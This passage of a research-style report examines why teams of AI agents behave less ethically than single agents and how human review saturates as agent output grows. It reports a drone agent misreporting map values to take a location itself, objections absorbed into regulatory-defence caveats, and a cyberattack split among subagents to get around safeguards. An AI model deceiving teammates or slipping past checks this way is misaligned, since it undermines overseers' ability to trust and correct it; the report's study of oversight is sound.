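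Coders could communicate with one another only through the approval step, so it was also their last chance to notice a missing constraint. If the existing tests covered only what the tickets asked for, they would have omitted it too. A likely reason the reviewers did not catch the omission is that each was a coder with its own part to finish, and nobody had asked it to check the product against the original brief. Tiredness, a common reason people approve work carelessly, cannot be the explanation here.

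This team had mandatory review and still scored lower than a single agent. In the example company, the equivalent would be a manager that leaves "two patients must never get the same slot" out of every ticket. The calendar code and the messaging code could each pass their tests and be approved, and the clinics would still get double bookings. The company's critic has a better chance of noticing the omission because it checks each change against the clinic's request and the company's goal, but only if it receives both.

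Partly specified tasks may be especially risky. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* that agents did well when assignments were very clear, because they followed instructions, and when assignments were very vague, because they adapted. They did worst in between, when their attempts to adapt clashed with their roles. A ticket that describes the code in detail but omits one constraint is plausibly an example.

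### An objection that never reaches the final draft

In the consultancy, the loss happened between agents that had noticed the ethical problem and the agent that wrote the proposal. In the bank example, the transcripts suggest this sequence.

1. An agent that considers the whole request objects to targeting poorer customers. Agents with narrower jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, carry on with them.
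2. The narrower agents often ignore the objector's emails. If an agent refuses to take part, the others stop writing to it and send their work to agents that are still contributing.
3. The communications director gathers what it has received, which is mostly projections, customer segments and sales plans.
4. The request's 25% profit target now has detailed material behind it and the objection has little, so the final proposal is about reaching the target.

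No agent has to decide that profit matters more than fairness. Each step also makes the next more likely, because the agents that remain in the conversation are those willing to continue. Suppose each of five agents has a 30% chance of refusing, independently of the others. If the organization drops whoever refuses and continues with the rest, it abandons the proposal only when all five refuse, which happens 0.24% of the time. Copies of one model would tend to refuse together, so the true figure would be higher, but it would still be below the 30% for a single agent unless the copies always agreed.

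Objections that did get through often changed form. When one agent proposed something unethical, others tended to add caveats rather than reject it, which Shen and colleagues attribute to training that makes agents accommodate requests. The bank's proposal included a "Compliance Documentation Framework" because some agents had raised ethical concerns. It recommends recording business reasons for the targeting so that the bank can defend itself to regulators. The bank had also asked for strategies it could defend against claims of predatory lending, so the objections may have survived only in the form the client wanted.

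That makes uptake harder to measure than the earlier examples suggested. The objections changed the proposal, so they would look successful if we only counted changes, but the bank would still have targeted the same customers. A better measure would be whether the final product still contains what the critic objected to.

This evidence comes from reading transcripts, and the researchers do not report how often each step occurred or how much of the gap it explains. They describe ignored emails as a common pattern, but the full proposal they print as an example came from a variant of the experiment that instructed agents to disregard ethics. That proposal scored 6.2 out of 7 on business and 1.6 on ethics. With ordinary instructions, the best-documented pattern is the milder one, in which the objection becomes a caveat.

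### What changed the gap and what did not

The choice of model made the largest difference. With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap almost disappeared in the consultancy and on the sepsis task. On the news task, Opus 4.5 raised the ethics scores of single agents by 0.21 but left the gap about as large as before. If the gap stayed exactly the same, a team of Opus 4.5 agents would score about 0.07 higher than a single Opus 4.1 agent. Better training had improved the team, but the team was still less careful than one of its agents working alone.

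Averages can also hide rare failures. In two consultancy scenarios, one about an auto plant and the other about influencing opinion before an election, organizations of Opus 4.5 agents produced a few proposals with very low ethics scores. On the software tasks, ethics scores still fell as the number of Opus 4.5 agents rose from one to eight.

OpenAI's models did not show the same pattern. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores both as a single agent and in organizations, so the organizations had little room to score lower. With GPT-5 mini, single agents were more effective than organizations, whose members often failed to send emails or to format them correctly. The pattern therefore seems to require a model that is ethical enough alone for its score to fall in an organization, and capable enough to work in a team. All the tested models date from 2025, and it is not yet known whether the gap exists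 in the much stronger models of late 2026. The Opus 4.5 results suggest different answers for different tasks.

The arrangement of the agents mattered much less. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy with 3 to 16 agents, arranged in hierarchies, flat groups, hub-and-spoke networks and random networks. They also varied the roles, the links between agents, and the share of agents instructed to ignore ethics. That share had the clearest effect. Versions with more ordinarily instructed agents scored higher on ethics and lower on business. Hierarchies and hubs slightly lowered both scores.

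This result is limited because none of the features the researchers varied gave an objecting agent the power to stop a proposal. NASA's safety staff lacked that power, and Vijayaraghavan and colleagues gave it to their critics. A new reporting line would not help if the agent receiving the reports could still ignore them. The researchers leave remedies to future work, suggesting agents that monitor the others or constraints on the whole organization. The software team's experience suggests that a monitor would need the original brief and that an approval step alone would be too weak.

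The experiment also did not vary queues or compute. Every agent in the consultancy produced output in every round, so the low uptake of objections cannot be attributed to objectors waiting for a turn or running out of budget. The study does make scheduling neglect look more dangerous, because an objection that arrives after the communications director has finished writing would have the same effect as one that nobody reads. To test this, a researcher could run the same consultancy with objections delivered on time or two rounds late, and with or without the power to block the proposal. If late delivery lowered ethics scores only when objectors could block, the queue would matter mainly in organizations that already give objections some force.

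In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson concludes from three recent cases outside the laboratory that safe behavior by individual agents may not carry over to groups. In one case, a hacking group divided a cyberattack among subagents to get around safeguards. The hacking group split the task deliberately, while the news team's project manager left a constraint out of a ticket by accident. In both cases, an agent that saw only part of the task had less reason to object.

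### Managers that the workers cannot see

The agents in Shen and colleagues' study knew who they were working with, but in some systems a manager edits or redistributes messages without the workers knowing it exists. Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, studied groups of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents with a visible leader, a hidden manager or no leader. The hidden manager's edits appeared to workers as an announcement that team policy had changed. Half the groups also received long ethical instructions.

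In the first part, 150 groups discussed a scenario in which an automated facility makes increasingly abusive demands and finally orders them to expel a member into the freezing cold. Fukui measured what he calls dissociation with an index that rises with protective language and the share of an agent's actions that are private monologue, and falls with sexual content. In the second part, groups reviewed a software specification with three planted errors.

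Fukui registered seven primary hypotheses before analyzing any data, but he had already collected all the discussions and was still collecting the code reviews. The main prediction held. Among groups with the long ethical instructions, the index averaged 0.65 with a hidden manager and −0.34 with a visible leader, a difference of about one standard deviation. The data did not support a second prediction, that a visible leader would raise the index above that of a leaderless group. Fukui could not test the hypotheses about an effect on the work itself, because every group found at least one planted error.

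The more striking results came from exploratory analyses that Fukui had not registered. Private monologue made up 44% of hidden managers' actions, compared with 11% for their workers and 22% for visible leaders. Hidden managers spoke less in public than their workers, while visible leaders spoke more than theirs. Workers under a hidden manager did not know that there was a manager, yet private monologue made up 11% of their actions, compared with 6% for members of leaderless groups.

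The instructions may explain part of this, because they told the hidden manager that members could not see its statements directly, which is a good reason to make fewer of them. This also affects the registered result. Protective and sexual language differed little between groups with hidden managers and groups with visible leaders, so most of the difference in the index came from private monologue. By Fukui's reported averages, about half of the increase in monologue came from the manager itself.

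The perfect error detection is also less informative than it looks, because Fukui scored it by searching for keywords, and all 60 groups that reviewed a specification with no planted errors also produced at least one match. Passages about the contradiction and security flaw contained many more matches when those errors were planted, but groups often discussed privacy with or without a planted error. The code review could therefore have missed a moderate effect on quality.

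The study did not measure the groups' goals, so it is weak evidence about changes in a shared goal. It suggests at most that, on one model, hiding a manager changes how agents talk. The practical problem for a critic would probably be that if a hidden manager removes a warning and sends out the rest as unsigned policy, the critic cannot tell who removed it or whom to ask.

### Penalties for idleness

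An organization can also weaken a role by rewarding the wrong activity. In a simulated warehouse, Huang and colleagues combined a shared reward with a penalty for idling, and agents left their assigned roles to take over others' work. The researchers describe this behavior as opportunistic and a threat to a stable division of labor. In their other experiments, agents with fixed roles generally kept to them, even when they should have stopped to ask a question. The incentives are therefore a plausible reason that the warehouse agents left their roles, although the settings differed in other ways.

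Two of their other simulations show how individual rewards can work against a shared goal. In the first, agents had five rounds to divide up a three-step project, and each agent could claim only one step. When one step was worth five points and the other two were worth one point each, though all took the same time, the agents failed to cover all three steps in any of three runs. The agents had been told that the project would fail if a step remained unassigned, but each put off taking a one-point step, hoping another agent would take it.

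In the second experiment, one drone received a map and reported the value of each location to another drone, which had no other source of information. Both were supposed to put the team's score first and their own second. The first drone misreported 72 of 128 values, with false reports in all eight runs. In one run it reported that a location worth two points was worth nothing, then took that location itself. Some of the errors may have been unintentional, but they show the risk of sending a critic's warning through an agent that has its own score to protect.

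None of these simulations included a critic or strategist under an idleness penalty, so what follows is inference. Both roles spend much of their time waiting. If the example company's strategist works for two hours in a 168-hour week, it would lose 166 points a week under a penalty of one point per idle hour, while the benefit of a better plan might take months to appear. It could avoid the penalty by rewriting the plan every hour, but that would keep changing the workers' instructions. It could also write code instead, but then no agent would be doing the strategist's job, even though the company still listed the role.

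A critic would have similar options. It could take coding tickets between reviews, and would then either leave its own code unreviewed or approve it itself. It could also reject correct work more often, since each rejection creates another review and makes it look busier. A penalty might help if it led the critic to spend its spare time rereading code it had approved too quickly. The outcome would depend on whether the company counted rereading as work.

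Paperclip and OneManCompany have no such penalty, but people could still create the same pressure. An engineer might, for example, remove the least active agents to tidy up the company, or write "never sit idle" into every agent's instructions. A simple test would be to add that sentence to half of a set of otherwise identical runs and measure the share of changes reviewed by an agent other than the author. Measuring the critic's activity would not be enough, because it would probably rise whether or not more changes were reviewed.

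## Human reviewers: how limited attention is spread over many agents

The example company's human reviewer reads up to 20 items in an eight-hour day, or one every 24 minutes, however many workers the company runs. If each worker produces 15 items a day, five workers produce 75 and 50 workers produce 750.

| | 5 workers | 50 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Items produced per day | 75 | 750 |
| Share the reviewer can read at 24 minutes each | 27% | 2.7% |
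| Time per item if the reviewer looks at everything | 6.4 minutes | 38 seconds |
| Average time between readings of the strategist's weekly plan | About 4 weeks | About 38 weeks |

The last row assumes that the reviewer picks items at random. The reviewer is then as likely to read the plan as any code change, but with 50 workers, most of a year passes between readings of the plan.

*Oversight saturation* means that agents produce more decisions than people can review. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list it among the failures that systems of agents can cause. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before the output becomes too advanced for experts to understand.

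### Approval requests and tired reviewers

Many systems ask a person for approval before an agent does something risky, such as deleting files or deploying code. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, discuss *approval fatigue*, in which people approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention. They also argue that long use of automation weakens the skills people need to oversee it.

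If reviewers tire, sending them more requests could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, 83 of which he had labeled as dangerous. A program scores each action for risk. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a simulated reviewer, who catches a dangerous action with probability

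$$r = \max\bigl(0.2,\ 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\ \ell - C)\bigr),$$

where $\ell$ is the number of reviews so far and $C$ is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, 80% by the 35th and only 20% from the 65th onward.

A dangerous action gets through if the program lets it run or if the tired reviewer approves it. Sending more actions to the reviewer reduces the first risk but increases the second, so the safest share to send is somewhere between none and all.

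| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all go to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These figures come from a simulation with no human reviewers. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and acknowledges that the result follows directly from it. Under that curve, a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes and a tired one never recovers, even after a break. The labels are also open to dispute. When three language-model personas sorted the same actions, one labeled 87 of them safe and another only 45.

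The order of requests matters in this model too. If the reviewer saw all 83 dangerous actions before any safe ones, the formula implies that fewer than 40% of them would get through, even if every action were sent for review. No real program could sort actions that well, but the result suggests that a company should consider when its reviewer sees the most important items as well as how many it sends.

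### What people check in practice

Deployed agents have often depended heavily on people. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed developers of 86 systems in regular or pilot use. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Of the 31 who answered a question about evaluation, 74% relied on people to check the output.

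Such a short limit would be hard to keep in a large organization. If a step takes 30 seconds, a worker that stops after ten steps needs a person every five minutes. Five workers would then send about one request a minute, and 50 would send one every six seconds until they were all waiting for replies. The survey dates from 2025, and agents now often work alone for much longer, so they interrupt people less often but leave more work to check each time.

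For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025. The developers set limits before a task, drafted plans with the agent and reviewed the finished code, but rarely watched the agent while it worked. How closely they reviewed the code depended on its purpose. One developer approved every line of code meant for a larger system, while another was content to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

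The developers interviewed also took shortcuts. Many treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, or accepted code because it passed the tests. Others skimmed summaries, or trusted the agent when they didn't know the programming language. One developer gave two agents the same prompt and was more confident when they agreed, although agents built on similar models can make the same mistake. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, and most gave their agents small tasks, so the interviews show that these habits exist but not how common they are.

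Reviewers may not notice what they are missing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. The participants were confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a specific fault.

### A company that doubled its output

The best long-run evidence comes from a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

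The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The average load per reviewer therefore roughly doubled, and the nature of review changed.

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
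| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. The number of pull requests tripled and the share with no human review rose from 11% to 32%, so about nine times as many went unreviewed by a human.

Still, the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository.

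These findings count against the prediction that software quickly gets worse when people review less of it. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or many of the earlier human reviews may have found little.

The result is weaker evidence that thin review is harmless. Suppose 2% of human-reviewed changes and 3% of the others contain a serious defect. Raising the unreviewed share from 11% to 32% would then raise the overall defect rate from 2.1% to only 2.3%, which would be hard to notice. He et al. also caution that counting reversals misses many defects, outages and maintenance problems. In Repenning and Sterman's case studies, the damage from skipped maintenance sometimes took years to appear, while He et al.'s study ended ten months after the announcement.

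Reversals also measure the quality of the workers' code. If the workers carry out a strategist's outdated plan well, nobody has a reason to reverse their changes.

Human reviewers also appear to give each line of public code less attention. Bodkin and colleagues studied AI projects from 224 organizations and compared early 2024 with the three quarters up to June 2026. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the later period. Human comments per line fell by 54% on changes with no detected AI use and by 64% on changes with it. People therefore probably wrote only slightly more comments than before, on nearly three times as much code.

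Review was least common for 42 accounts that used automation to submit very large numbers of changes. The share of their changes that people reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to a low of less than 30%. Among projects that were active throughout, the later figure was about 40%, so part of the drop came from the data covering different projects over time.

### Which roles people see

Whether an agent triggers an approval request depends on what it is about to do. Turan's examples are commands, file edits and deployments, and in the example company most of these come from workers. The strategist writes a plan and the critic writes a verdict, so neither would normally trigger a request. A critic that stops working doesn't trigger one either. A reviewer who spends the day answering requests could therefore see a lot of the workers and almost nothing of the other two roles.

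This is an inference, because none of these studies counted human reviews by agent role. The closest evidence is mixed. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed gave plans a lot of attention, and Paperclip requires its user to review the chief executive agent's strategy. However, those developers were planning tasks they had just assigned, whereas nobody may be waiting to read a company plan that a strategist agent revises every Monday.

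Bodkin and colleagues' data on automated accounts suggest that the busiest contributors get the least review per item. If reviewers treat agents the same way, they would be less likely to read a worker's change than a strategist's plan. Workers could still take up nearly all of the reviewers' time because they produce so much more.

Critics pose a different problem when they decide what the reviewer sees, because a critic's failure can go unnoticed. Suppose the company with 50 workers sends a person only the changes that its critic flags. If the critic flags 2% of 750 daily changes, the reviewer gets 15 a day, which is manageable. If a faulty update makes the critic approve everything, the reviewer gets none, and the day looks unusually good. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed guard against this by having experts check a random sample of the outputs their AI judge was confident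 about, in addition to the doubtful ones it sends them.

A company could measure the imbalance directly by planting one error in a code change, one in an approval by the critic and one in a plan, then recording which errors its reviewer finds. It would have to repeat the test many times and remove any planted error before it reached a clinic.

### Sampling each role separately

The reviewer cannot read 750 changes a day but can still find out whether a role is failing regularly. If a fraction $f$ of a role's outputs are faulty, the chance of finding at least one fault in $n$ random checks is

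$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

Bodkin and colleagues use this calculation to plan audits in which researchers must explain AI-written work without help from AI. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, an auditor needs 45 checks if 5% of cases are failures, 22 if 10% are, and 9 if 25% are. These numbers barely change with the total number of cases, so at a 5% failure rate, 45 checks are enough whether a critic has approved 500 changes or 50,000.

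Suppose the example company's reviewer reserves five of the day's 20 items for changes the critic has approved. If 5% of the approvals are wrong, the reviewer has a 90% chance of finding a wrong one within nine working days. A reviewer who recognizes only half of the wrong approvals would need 91 checks, or about 18 days, for the same chance.

Sampling can reveal a bad habit but will miss most individual mistakes. If a single change lets two patients book the same slot, it will probably reach the clinics unless the critic or a test catches it. Sampling also works poorly for strategists, because it takes most of a year to collect 45 weekly plans. Reading every plan is more practical, since at two hours each they would take 5% of a 40-hour week, however many workers the company had.

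### Reviewing plans before work starts

An early review can prevent many later errors if the original error occurs early. Wang and colleagues used a language model to trace 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the first error that led to each failure. This error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 13 runs it occurred during task setup, usually because a manager gave its team a garbled or different task. In another 24 it occurred while an agent was planning or choosing its next action.

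Those 37 runs, or 39% of the total, set a rough upper limit on what a review of the initial plan could have caught. The true figure is probably lower, because agents also plan in the middle of a run. In 34 other runs, the error arose while agents were carrying out the work.

The model that traced the errors also judged which safeguards could have addressed them. It chose human review for 33% of the runs and a fixed statement of the task's goal, limits and acceptance criteria for 67%. These judgments are based on logs, not trials, but they suggest that writing such a statement is a good use of a reviewer's time. A person could add "two patients must never get the same slot" to the acceptance criteria once, and the critic could then check every change against it.

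Reviewing a plan can also create false confidence if people then assume that the agents followed it, so the reviewer still needs to compare some of the finished work with the plan. The reviewer also needs to check later revisions, since a strategist's main job is to change the plan.

### Reserving time for critics and strategists

Urgent requests can easily take up the time a reviewer needs for sampling and plan review. A company could reserve four of the reviewer's 20 daily items for plans and critics' approvals. With 50 workers, this would reduce the share of changes the reviewer reads from 2.7% to 2.1%, a small loss. With five workers, the share would fall from 27% to 21%.

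Reviewers should probably handle the reserved items first each day. In Turan's model, a reviewer who reads a plan after 65 approvals catches one problem in five. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and adding deliberate pauses at important decisions. Rotation should help with fatigue, but it requires a second person who understands the work.

Reserving time does more harm when work cannot continue without a person's approval. Suppose 15 changes a day need approval, arriving at random and taking varying amounts of time, as in the earlier queueing examples. If reviewers can handle 20 changes a day, the average change waits a little over an hour. If they can handle only 16, it waits seven and a half working hours. The manager would then have a strong reason to take back the reserved time.

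The company could avoid this by hiring another reviewer or by using agents that need less review. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much review an agent needs. In a test that Wang and colleagues cite, two systems working alone differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, but people had to review 29.6% of one system's cases and 39.2% of the other's to reach the same level of reliability.
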